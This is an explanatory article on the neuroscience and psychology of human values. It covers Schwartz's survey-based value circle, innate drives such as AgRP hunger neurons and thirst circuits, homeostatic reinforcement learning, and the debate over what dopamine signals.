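# Where human values come from in the brain: innate drives, cortical prediction and learning

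## What "values" means and which parts of the brain are involved

Human values are the things that people care about: food and comfort, friends, success, fairness, the faith they grew up in. Neuroscience, psychology and philosophy all help explain where they come from. Genes and early development set the rough layout of a person's brain at birth, but nobody could predict from the genes which loyalties and ambitions that person will have decades later. Researchers study how these develop by recording from nerve cells in animals, scanning people's brains as they make choices, and surveying tens of thousands of people. They use the word "value" in different senses.

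In an online discussion, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, one participant said that "human values" could mean everything a person wants or prefers, or whatever the person would name if asked about their deepest values, perhaps after time to reflect. For example, suppose two siblings smoke and both want to stop, but only one succeeds, while the other keeps trying and failing for the rest of his life. Judging by what they do, their values differ in the first sense, but judging by what they would tell a friend, they share the same values in the second. The participant thought that most people mean the second. The first is easier to investigate because it is a question about how the brain works, while the second also takes some philosophy to decide on the proper definition.

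The siblings' case involves more than two meanings of "values". Some things, such as warmth to someone who is cold, feel good or bad without any learning. The signal behind these feelings is *primary reward*, and nicotine comes close to producing it directly by acting chemically on the brain's reward circuits. *Learned value* is the brain's estimate, from experience, of how much reward a thing or situation will bring. It is why the first coffee of the morning can start a craving for a cigarette. A *desire* is a learned want for something the person has a concept of, and each sibling starts out with two that conflict, one for a cigarette and one to be rid of the habit. A *personal value* is a broader goal, such as security or pleasure, that a person ranks as important across many situations, not only smoking. An *endorsed value* is one that the person stands by on reflection, whatever they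 want at the moment.

So the siblings may share every endorsed value and differ only in learned value. Perhaps nicotine affected one of them more strongly, or perhaps he lives with another smoker and sees cigarettes all day. Or they may differ in personal values, if one of them ranks enjoyment above caution. We can't tell which from the example. A third smoker could think it over and decide that the pleasure is worth the risk, in which case she endorses her desire to smoke. Someone else may notice that status matters to him in everything he does, and wish that it didn't.

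Endorsement is the hardest of these ideas to define. Another participant in the same discussion describes choosing between a weekend at home and a weekend's skiing. People tend to redescribe such options until one feels right. Staying home goes from "warm and cozy" to "lazy and boring", and being cold and tired on the slopes becomes a chance to train resilience. On this view, whether a pull toward one option counts as a bias or a real value depends partly on the person's other motives and self-image. If so, people partly create their values by reflecting on them, even though they seem only to be discovering them.

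### Choices and questionnaires

Neuroscientists mostly study learned value, and they infer it from choices. *Representations of Value in the Brain* defines the value of a reward as a combination of everything that makes it more or less desirable, including its size, probability, delay and required effort, and adds that only an agent's actions can reveal it. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, describe the typical experiment, in which volunteers in a scanner choose between consumer goods or indicate how much they like each one. The researchers use the answers to calculate a value for each item, then search for brain regions whose activity changes systematically with that value.

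This method rests on the idea that the brain uses a common currency. To choose between chocolate and a salad, a person has to weigh taste against health, so the two must end up on one scale somewhere. Activity in the regions that researchers have found in this way does predict which of two items a person will pick, at least when the difference in liking is fairly large. It is less clear whether there is only one currency. *Understanding psychiatric disorder by capturing ecologically relevant features of learning and decision-making* cites ample evidence that the brain contains several valuation systems. Also, if choices reveal value, the sibling who goes on smoking values the next cigarette more than going without it, and his wish to stop doesn't register unless an experimenter happens to offer him a choice that can reveal it.

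Psychologists who study personal values measure them by asking people. The scheme they use most comes from Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Respondents to his original survey rate how important 56 items, such as social justice, are to them as guiding principles. People with little schooling found that hard, so a later version uses 21 short portraits of other people. *Worldviews and Values as Bases for Political Orientations* quotes one, of a man who finds it very important to show his abilities and wants others to admire what he does. Respondents rate how much he resembles them on a six-point scale, and a high rating raises their score for the value of achievement.

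The portraits are deliberately general, because answers to a question about a specific issue can shift with current conditions, which makes them a poor guide to what someone cares about across a lifetime of situations. An older survey classed people as "materialists" or "post-materialists" by the goals they chose for their country, one of which was fighting rising prices. Schwartz recounts that when researchers replaced that goal with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high.

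Schwartz's ten basic values are these:

| Value | Central goal | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence that others recognise | Self-enhancement |
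| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would harm others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
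| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, so the last row joins the first. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and opposite values conflict when people act on them. Pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others, so achievement sits opposite benevolence. Success also tends to bring status and authority, so achievement sits next to power. The two broad oppositions are between self-enhancement and self-transcendence, and between openness to change and conservation. *Basic Human Values* derives the ten from requirements that Schwartz takes to be universal: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. He derives conformity, for example, from the fact that interactions break down if everyone acts on every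 impulse.

Samples from 67 nations support the arrangement. Schwartz also had researchers in 18 countries add items they thought were missing from a local point of view, and these fit within the existing ten values. People differ a good deal in which values they put first, so the claim of universality is mainly about which values are compatible and which conflict. The number of values is not fixed at ten. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that researchers can divide the circle as finely as a study needs because it is a continuum, and a newer version has 19 values. All of this evidence comes from patterns in people's answers, so it gives no reason to expect ten separate mechanisms in the brain.

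That gap is why drawing conclusions about one kind of value from another requires care. Brosch and Sander use "economic value" for what choices between goods reveal and "core value" for what Schwartz measures, and they note that research on the two has proceeded more or less separately. Economic value applies to one concrete choice, while core values are supposed to last and to apply across many situations. A brain scan that shows where a person registers the worth of a snack doesn't explain why that person ranks benevolence above power. Core values are also an unreliable guide to particular choices, since many people call protecting the environment an important value but don't act on it consistently. Brosch and Sander suspect that core values raise or lower the economic value of particular options, and a few early brain scans fit this idea. But the studies they cite used only financial decisions,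 and they offer their model as a starting point.

### The parts of the brain

Each brain region in this research does several jobs, but one job matters most for the study of values. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the forebrain, monitors the state of the body and sets off drives such as hunger and thirst. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs innate reflexes and has its own visual system. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the brainstem's superior colliculus detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

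Dopamine neurons sit mostly in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem. Many of them signal something close to a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives, or newly expects, and the reward they had expected. Much of their dopamine goes to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures under the cortex. The striatum learns which actions and situations lead to reward. The amygdala, a cluster of cells inside the temporal lobe, seems to pick out whatever is relevant to a person's current needs and goals.

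The remaining parts belong to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Sensory cortex builds a representation of what is out there, such as a face or a cigarette packet. Orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, keeps track of what foods are worth and of the cues that predict them, such as a café sign that makes someone think of coffee. Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes, may put different goods on one scale so that a person can compare them. *Economic and social values in the brain* compares this hypothesis with earlier observations that people whose ventromedial region works badly can become apathetic, indecisive and poor in judgment. The two frontal regions are next to each other, and scanning studies often report them as one.

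### The layered-brain mistake

Specialists in brain evolution long ago gave up the idea that the parts on that list evolved in layers, with a rational cortex added on top of a reptile's brain full of drives, though psychologists did not. The neuroscientist Paul MacLean made this idea famous as the "triune brain". He held that humans have a "reptilian complex" for basic functions such as movement and breathing, a limbic system for emotion, and a cortex for language and reasoning, and that the three evolved in that order. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) explains why the specialists rejected it.

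Species branch from common ancestors rather than forming a ladder from fish through rodents to humans, and complex nervous systems arose many times on separate branches, for instance in octopuses. Evolution also mostly modifies existing parts. A bat's wing is a modified forelimb, and the human cortex is a modified version of a structure that all vertebrates have. All mammals have a prefrontal cortex. *Five Breakthroughs* reports that even the lamprey, a jawless fish whose line split off very early, has basal ganglia and a pallium, the tissue from which the mammalian cortex evolved. The supposedly ancient parts have changed too. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* describes groups of cells in the human brainstem that other species seem to lack. The human cortex is large, but it evolved from older tissue rather than being added as a new layer, and biologists still argue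 about whether its prefrontal part is unusually large for a brain like ours.

The picture has been hard to correct. Cesario and colleagues checked 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Fourteen mentioned brain evolution, and only two of those described it correctly.

The idea of a reptilian brain beneath a rational one misrepresents values by treating every inner conflict as animal impulse against reason, so that the smoking sibling's relapse counts as a victory for the reptilian part. Cesario and colleagues find this mistake in research on willpower, where psychologists long set "hot" animal impulses against "cold" rational planning and so overlooked that all animals make trade-offs between options. A child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for a second may be acting sensibly if the adults around have proved unreliable. The smoker's conflict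 doesn't seem to fit the division either. His craving needs the cortex, because he has to recognise the packet and know where to buy another, and his wish to stop presumably owes something to fear and bodily discomfort, which depend heavily on regions below the cortex.

One distinction that survives is between circuits that work from birth and circuits that have to learn what to do. It concerns how a brain develops, not the evolutionary age of its parts. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who came to the question from AI safety research, builds his theory on this distinction. As Asterisk describes the theory, the hypothalamus and brainstem form the core of a "steering subsystem" that holds innate drives and reflexes, while the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum make up most of a "learning subsystem". Unlike MacLean's triune brain model, which classed the basal ganglia, including the striatum,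 as reptilian, Byrnes's theory groups the striatum with the cortex.

### Three proposed sources

Explanations of where values come from usually draw on three sources. The first is innate drives, which are motives with basic triggers set by genes and development. The second is predictive learning in the cortex. The brain predicts its next sensory input and corrects its errors, and in doing so builds a model of the world, including the concepts a person needs to care about anything as abstract as justice. The third is learning from reward and from other people, through pleasant and painful results, approval, example and instruction.

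Theorists disagree about how much innate drives, cortical prediction and learning each contribute to values. Byrnes argues that innate signals steer everything else. For him, the hard problem is explaining how a drive in the hypothalamus can come to respond to a learned idea such as "an important scientist", which the hypothalamus cannot represent. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a self-described speculative essay that draws heavily on Byrnes, gives the cortex the larger role. It treats values as mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn much as they learn the rest of their language and which rewards then tie loosely to behaviour. Schwartz, who studies values through surveys, counts only two sources: inborn needs or temperament, and social experience. He adds that the first limits what the second can achieve, so parents and teachers have to tolerate a fair amount of hedonism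 and stimulation in the young, even when it is disruptive.

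## Innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem

Hunger is one of the most closely studied innate drives. Much of the research concerns AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus named after a protein they release. Researchers can switch these cells on and off in mice and record their natural activity, which lets them study how the state of the body leads to hunger and how hunger affects behavior.

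### Hunger

An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which makes AgRP neurons fire faster. Peptide YY from a full gut and leptin from fat cells slow them down, though leptin takes hours to work. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* explains that AgRP neurons have their own leptin receptors, and that leptin makes them produce less of the chemicals they use to signal to other cells. During a fast, ghrelin rises and leptin falls, so the neurons gradually become more active.

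Researchers use optogenetics to find out what this activity does. They give one type of neuron a light-sensitive protein, then make those neurons fire by shining light on them through a thin fibre. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), switching on only 800 AgRP neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes. They ate more when more neurons responded to the light, and when the light flashed faster or for longer. The mice ate rather than drank, and they needed no training. They had presumably learned from earlier meals what food is, but they didn't have to learn to want it when these neurons fired.

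AgRP neurons also motivate mice to work for food. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) trained mice to press a lever for food pellets, with each pellet requiring more presses than the one before. Well-fed mice normally pressed very little, but after an hour of AgRP stimulation they pressed the food lever about 223 times and a second lever, which gave no food, only 28 times. The mice had learned how to get food during training, and the stimulation motivated them to do it.

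In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015, *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*) recorded the natural activity of AgRP neurons using a protein that glows more brightly when the cells fire. An injection of ghrelin raised the signal by about 70% within five minutes, as expected. But when the researchers gave a pellet of chow to mice that had fasted overnight, the signal unexpectedly dropped by more than a third, almost entirely before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter lowered the signal more than chow did, and also lowered it in well-fed mice whose neurons didn't respond to chow. When the researchers took the food away, activity climbed back over several minutes.

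AgRP neurons respond to the body's energy stores, but they also receive information about what food is available and how good it is. The animal has probably learned some of this information. In mice that had never encountered chocolate, the neurons responded to it the first time, but by the fourth trial the response was more than twice as fast. Even the cells central to an innate drive can therefore use learned information.

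AgRP neurons go quiet when an animal sees food, so it was unclear how they could make it eat a whole meal. In 2016 experiments, researchers used light to stimulate these neurons in mice for an hour with no food in the cage, and supplied food only after turning the light off. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night's fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and delaying the food by half an hour only modestly reduced the effect of a longer stimulation. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes this lasting hunger to neuropeptide Y, a chemical that the neurons release and that keeps acting after they fall silent.

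Findings conflict on whether the activity of these AgRP neurons is unpleasant. Mice avoid having them switched on, and they come to prefer flavours and places that they experienced while the neurons were switched off. This fits the everyday idea that hunger feels bad and eating brings relief. In 2015, Chen and colleagues suggested that this could also teach animals to eat the food they find, because finding it would quiet their hunger only briefly unless they ate. A year later, however, they reported that AgRP activity is positively reinforcing, meaning that animals act as if it were worth having, and that it works by making food more rewarding.

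Both findings may be right, because the effect could depend on whether food is coming. People often enjoy hunger when they can smell dinner cooking, but find it miserable when there is nothing to eat. The experiments measure what mice approach and avoid, which is good evidence about reward but only indirect evidence about feelings.

The importance of AgRP neurons also depends on when an animal loses them. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, adult mice starve to death if researchers destroy these cells, but mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally. The young brain apparently develops another way to produce feeding. Genes and early development seem to ensure that a mouse will want food, but they don't make this depend on one irreplaceable group of cells.

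### Thirst

Thirst works in a partly similar way. The subfornical organ, a small structure in the forebrain, lacks the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood, so its cells can directly detect when the body is short of water. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* summarises earlier experiments which found that one group of these cells is necessary and sufficient for drinking, and that stimulating that group is unpleasant. It concludes that animals drink to end this unpleasant signal.

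When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in mice that had already drunk enough, the mice licked a water spout about 508 times, compared with 3 times for controls. But an hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect on how much they drank later. Unlike hunger, this artificial thirst ended as soon as the neurons stopped firing. Evolution seems to have built the two drives differently, though both lead an animal to seek what it lacks.

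### Reward as the correction of a deficit

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed a mathematical account of what hunger and thirst have in common. It combined theories of homeostasis and reinforcement learning, using each to fill a gap in the other. Homeostasis is the process by which the body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Older theories of it explained why a lack of food should make an animal go and eat, but not how the animal forms a complicated plan for getting food in an unpredictable world. Theories of reinforcement learning assumed that animals try to get as much reward as possible, and used this to explain how they learn such plans, but didn't explain what makes something rewarding.

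They start with a *set point*, the ideal value of some bodily variable. The *drive*, D, is a measure of how far the body is from the set point. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose that an animal's energy level is h, that the set point is 10, and that the drive is the squared distance between them, so D = (10 − h)². A meal raises the energy level by 3. The numbers are made up, but they show how the rule works:

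| Energy before | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same meal is worth 27 to a very hungry animal, 9 to a slightly hungry one, and −9 to one that has already had enough. The reward is 6(10 − h) − 9, where h is the animal's energy level, so it falls steadily as the animal fills up and reaches zero at 8.5. Greater hunger makes food more rewarding because the drive is the squared distance from the set point. If it were the plain distance, the meal would be worth 3 at an energy level of either 4 or 7.

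The reward function, the rule that turns a situation and a bodily state into primary reward, is the same in every row of the table. Only the animal's state changes. So if someone loves bread at noon and can't face it an hour later, we can't conclude that what they fundamentally care about has changed, because an unchanged reward function would produce the same behaviour.

Real animals have several needs at once. The full formula raises each variable's distance from its set point to a power n, adds the results, and takes the m-th root of the sum. Keramati and Gutkin choose n greater than m, and m greater than 1, partly so that one need reduces the reward from satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the meal is still worth 27 to an animal at an energy level of 4 that has plenty of water. If its water level is also 6 below the set point, the same meal is worth only about 14. A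 very thirsty animal should therefore be less interested in food, even if it is just as short of energy.

The theory also implies that an animal needs some impatience to survive, although economists and psychologists often regard impatience as a weakness. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that seeks as much reward as possible will also keep its body as close as possible to the set point, but only if it gives less weight to later rewards. If two animals start and finish the day with the same energy level, but one nearly starves in between, both collect the same total reward when all moments are weighed equally, because the starving animal's losses cancel against its later gains. An animal that cares more about the near future will try to correct a deficit quickly and put off getting into another one.

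Animals can also learn to act before a deficit appears. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which a cue came before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop shrank over eight days as the animals learned to prepare for it. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated animal that learned from the theory's reward rule showed much the same pattern. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that animals could learn to prepare voluntarily, for example by pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming.

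Food takes time to digest, so the brain has to judge how rewarding a mouthful is before the food has its full effect on the body. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates this effect from taste and other sensations in the mouth. If the estimate is too high, the animal may keep eating very tasty food that its body doesn't need. Other researchers have since extended the approach to dopamine and the appetite for salt (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*) and to eating patterns over longer periods (*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*).

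The recordings from AgRP neurons fit the theory only partly. If the neurons' activity represents a deficit, the theory correctly predicts that food is more rewarding when they are active. It also predicts that activating them is unpleasant, which agrees with the finding that mice avoid this activation but not with the report that the neurons' activity is positively reinforcing. Their activity also falls before food reaches the animal's mouth, let alone its blood, so it can't simply measure how far the body is from its set point.

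### Motives without a set point

Many innate motives don't seem to involve a bodily variable that can be too high or too low. Pain warns of damage, and going without it doesn't create a need for it. Going without sex doesn't deplete anything an animal needs to stay alive. Young animals play when they are already warm and well fed. A curious person may learn how volcanoes form without correcting any bodily imbalance, and may end up with more questions than they started with.

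In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes replies to the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, which had tried to explain most of psychology with feedback loops like a thermostat's. He agrees that such loops exist and matter. But he doubts that even AgRP neurons work like a thermostat, which compares one measurement with one target. They combine signals from several hormones, and their effects include raising pain tolerance and reducing the energy used to produce heat, which both help an animal that is close to starving. He would call this feedback control in a broad sense, without a clear set point or error signal.

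Byrnes also rejects the claim that pleasure comes from correcting an error. He prefers to say that pleasure is a signal that something good is happening, and that correcting a bodily imbalance is one important example. It is reasonable to say that a person who enjoys a meal was short of food, but less helpful to say that a person who laughs at a joke was short of laughter, or that heroin feels good because it corrects a lack of heroin. A defender of the feedback theory could always invent another set point to explain each new pleasure, but then the theory would no longer predict anything.

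Emotions are another problem for the thermostat view. Angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, and anxious people dwell on what could go wrong. If anger and anxiety were error signals, we would expect people to try to reduce them.

Byrnes illustrates his alternative with the example of a full bladder. Stretch receptors send signals to innate circuits, which simultaneously trigger involuntary changes in the body, produce a conscious feeling, make that feeling unpleasant, and make it hard to think about anything else. The person then uses what they have learned about buildings and signs to find a toilet. On this view, the innate part of a drive supplies the discomfort, the relief and some reflexes, and learning supplies most of the behaviour. The same description could also apply to motives with no set point, if something other than a bodily deficit triggered them.

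This makes Keramati and Gutkin's formula a good model for one family of drives, but not for everything people care about. It also leaves open how many other innate drives there are.

### How many drives there might be

Some indirect evidence comes from counting types of brain cell. In 2023, several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain, made by sorting millions of neurons by which genes each one uses. The atlases contain thousands of distinct types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that most of this variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, not in the cortex or cerebellum, which have the most neurons. Areas of cortex with functions as different as vision and language consist largely of the same cell types in slightly different proportions, while most of the small clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem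 have types of their own.

Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's distinction between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. A region that learns can repeat the same circuit many times, because experience determines what each copy does. That would help explain how the human cortex became twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years, since evolution only had to make more copies. Innate drives and reflexes can't depend on experience to set them up. If each one deals with a different problem, each may need its own specialised cells, all of which the genome has to specify. Chen and Macosko conclude that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many drives and reflexes that together act as the brain's reward function.

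If Chen and Macosko are right, people are born with many more basic motives than hunger, thirst and a few others. Their list includes itch, nausea, loneliness and curiosity. Asterisk speculates that other species have their own basic motives, so beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks and young squirrels may be especially interested in acorns. Experiments in rodents support parts of the list. Besides the cells for thirst, researchers have found particular groups of cells that can produce itching, nausea, the need for air and something like the experience of social isolation.

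But the general conclusion is still a hypothesis. Chen and Macosko reviewed other people's data rather than testing the idea, and they posted the paper as a preprint in February 2026, before peer review. They thank Byrnes for inspiring the distinction and helping with the writing, so their paper isn't independent support for his theory.

Many of the cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem may belong to senses and reflexes rather than drives, a possibility that two of Chen and Macosko's own examples illustrate. The retina has dozens of types of neuron, many of which respond to a specific visual feature, such as upward motion, but none of them produces a drive. Swallowing is a complicated innate skill that needs brainstem circuits to coordinate dozens of muscles and keep food out of the airway. That doesn't mean people find swallowing rewarding in itself.

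Another possibility is that some of the variety is left over from development. Neurons that come from different parts of the embryo might keep using different genes even when they end up doing similar jobs. Researchers would then count several types of neuron that all serve one function.

Even where cells do serve drives, the number of cell types wouldn't equal the number of drives. AgRP neurons affect pain and body heat as well as eating, and hunger also involves the neighbouring POMC neurons, which reduce food intake. To find out how many drives there are, researchers would have to switch many more cell types on and off, as they have done for hunger and thirst, and see what the animal then seeks or avoids. The atlases also describe mice, so they can't show which drives are particular to humans.

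The cell counts are good evidence that evolution put a lot of specific detail into these regions, but much weaker evidence about how much of that detail concerns what an animal wants.

### What patients have felt

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain to treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and a few patients have described what they felt when an electrode stimulated the hypothalamus or brainstem. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus produced complex emotions. Bejjani and colleagues reported in 1999 that deep-brain stimulation had caused a brief but acute depression, which Chen and Macosko describe as despair. Parvizi and colleagues reported in 2022 that stimulating the hypothalamus had caused complex negative emotions, including shame.

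These cases are striking because people usually feel despair or shame about something. Being ashamed of lying to a friend, for example, requires an idea of what a lie is and of what the friend would think. If an electric current can produce the feeling without any such event, the feeling may depend on circuits below the cortex, even though the thoughts that normally trigger it depend on learning. This would support Chen and Macosko's claim that these regions are responsible for more than basic bodily needs.

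However, these cases alone can't establish that much. They are few, and the patients had serious illnesses that may have changed how their brains respond. An electric current affects all kinds of cells near the electrode, as well as fibres passing through, whereas optogenetics can target a single cell type. The current can also change activity in distant regions, including the cortex, so the place a surgeon stimulates may not be the place that produces the emotion. Patients also have to put their feelings into words, and someone who suddenly feels hot, tense and exposed may call it shame because that is the closest concept they have learned.

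Two of Chen and Macosko's other examples are especially uncertain. One is extreme generosity, for which they cite a paper on Parkinson's disease and dopamine. Many Parkinson's patients take drugs that act on dopamine, so medication could account for some of the effect. The other is déjà vu, in a patient who received stimulation targeting the hypothalamus and fornix. The fornix is a bundle of fibres that carries signals from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, so the déjà vu may have come from the memory system rather than an innate drive.

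## How reward learning creates new wants

Innate drives make food attractive to a hungry person, but nobody is born wanting a particular café or a bonus at work. People learn to want such things after finding that something good comes with them. In the most widely used theory of this learning, the brain continually predicts how much reward is coming and learns whenever the prediction is wrong.

### Learning from surprise

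Suppose an animal hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice. At first the tone has no learned value. Each time it sounds, the animal's brain works out a reward prediction error:

error = reward + discount × next value − current value

Here the current value is the value of the tone, and the next value is the learned value of whatever follows it. The discount, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The brain multiplies the error by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to the current value.

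Let the juice be worth 1 and the learning rate be 0.5. Nothing of value follows the juice, so the next value is 0.

| Pairing | Tone's value before | Error | Tone's value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The animal learns a lot from the first drop of juice and less from each later one. Once it fully expects the juice, its prediction has no error, so it learns nothing more.

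Suppose the experimenter now switches on a light before the tone, and let the discount be 1 to keep the sums simple. No juice arrives between the light and the tone, so the reward in the formula is 0. But the tone already has a value of 0.875, so the error for the light is 0 + 0.875 − 0 = 0.875, and the light's value rises from 0 to about 0.44. Over the next two trials it rises to about 0.69 and then 0.83, while the tone's value gets closer to 1. The light gets its value from the tone, which had no value a few trials earlier, and not directly from the juice.

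With a discount of 0.9, the light's value would level off at 0.9, and that of a cue before the light at 0.81. Value can pass back along a long chain, shrinking a little at each step. A student may start to care about a practice exam because it leads to the real one, which leads to a degree and then a salary. Money, a conditioned reinforcer, presumably gets much of its appeal in the same way.

### Evidence from dopamine neurons

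Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that dopamine neurons broadcast this error to the rest of the brain. In one of the experiments they reviewed, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual exactly when the juice was due.

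Nothing happened at the moment of that dip for the neurons to react to, so they must have received information about when the juice was due. Schultz and colleagues also simulated an animal that learned from two cues in a row. As it learned, the error signal moved back from the reward to the earlier cue, much as value passed from the tone to the light in the example above.

Dopamine neurons responded similarly to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Their signal can show that an outcome was better than expected, but not what was good about it. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal learning from this signal alone might approach food when it was thirsty. Other parts of the brain have to keep track of which reward is which.

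Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar water and researchers then add a visual cue, the rat learns little about the new cue because the sugar is no surprise. Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics to make dopamine neurons fire just as the expected sugar arrived, imitating a surprise. When the rats later met the visual cue alone, they spent more time at the sugar port than rats whose neurons had fired at other times or rats whose neurons didn't respond to the stimulation. The difference was clear on the first test trial, but over all three trials it fell just short of statistical significance.

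In another experiment, which gave stronger results, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar water with plain water, and most rats soon lost interest in the tone. Rats that got a burst of dopamine activity with the water kept going to the port. The next day, without any stimulation, they still got there faster than the others.

Artificial dopamine signals can also change what an animal chooses. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw two initially meaningless pictures. Juice followed both pictures, but one also came with stimulation of the monkeys' dopamine neurons. Within about 25 repetitions, the monkeys preferred that picture.

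### The dispute about what dopamine signals

These findings fit the standard theory, but other accounts of dopamine can explain many of them too. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals learn by looking backwards. When something good happens, the brain works out which events came before it more often than expected by chance, and treats them as possible causes. Dopamine then marks the events whose causes are worth learning. For example, a dog might often get a biscuit after a cupboard door opens. In the standard theory, the dog learns what share of door openings are followed by a biscuit, while in the rival theory it learns what share of biscuits came after the door opened. These shares will differ if the dog also gets biscuits on walks.

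The rival model reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in mice in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral (lower) striatum where many researchers expected to find reward prediction errors. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, whereas under the standard theory it should be largest at the start, when sugar is a complete surprise. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they don't seem to have needed time to learn that sugar is good.

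In other tests, sugar arrived three seconds after a sound. The dopamine response to the sound developed long before the mice began to lick in anticipation, although the standard theory predicts that the two develop together. When the researchers lengthened the wait to nine seconds, the mice soon learned to lick later. Discounting should have made the sound less valuable, but the dopamine response to it hardly changed.

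*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* discusses an experiment by Qian and colleagues, who defend the standard theory. They gave animals extra rewards that the usual cue didn't predict. These rewards weakened the animals' response to the usual cue more when they came without warning than when they followed a different cue. Qian and colleagues concluded that animals predict forwards from cues. *Memory erasure* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as much the same, so a reward that followed the different cue still seemed to have the usual kind of cause. The causal theory can explain the result this way only if animals do group the cues together.

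*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* raises a different problem. In the worked example, each pairing of tone and juice removes half of the remaining error, however long the animal waits between pairings. But in mice, the amount learned from each pairing grew in proportion to the time between rewards, so mice that had many pairings in an hour learned no more than mice that had a few. The formula could fit this result if the learning rate rose with the wait, but it doesn't explain why the rate would rise.

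Dopamine may also signal errors that have nothing to do with reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats that were learning to predict neutral cues. Dopamine release tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues and, later, their errors in predicting reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons taught rats which events went together without making the earlier cues valuable in themselves. If that is right, dopamine helps an animal learn which events lead to which others, but the value of those events must have another source.

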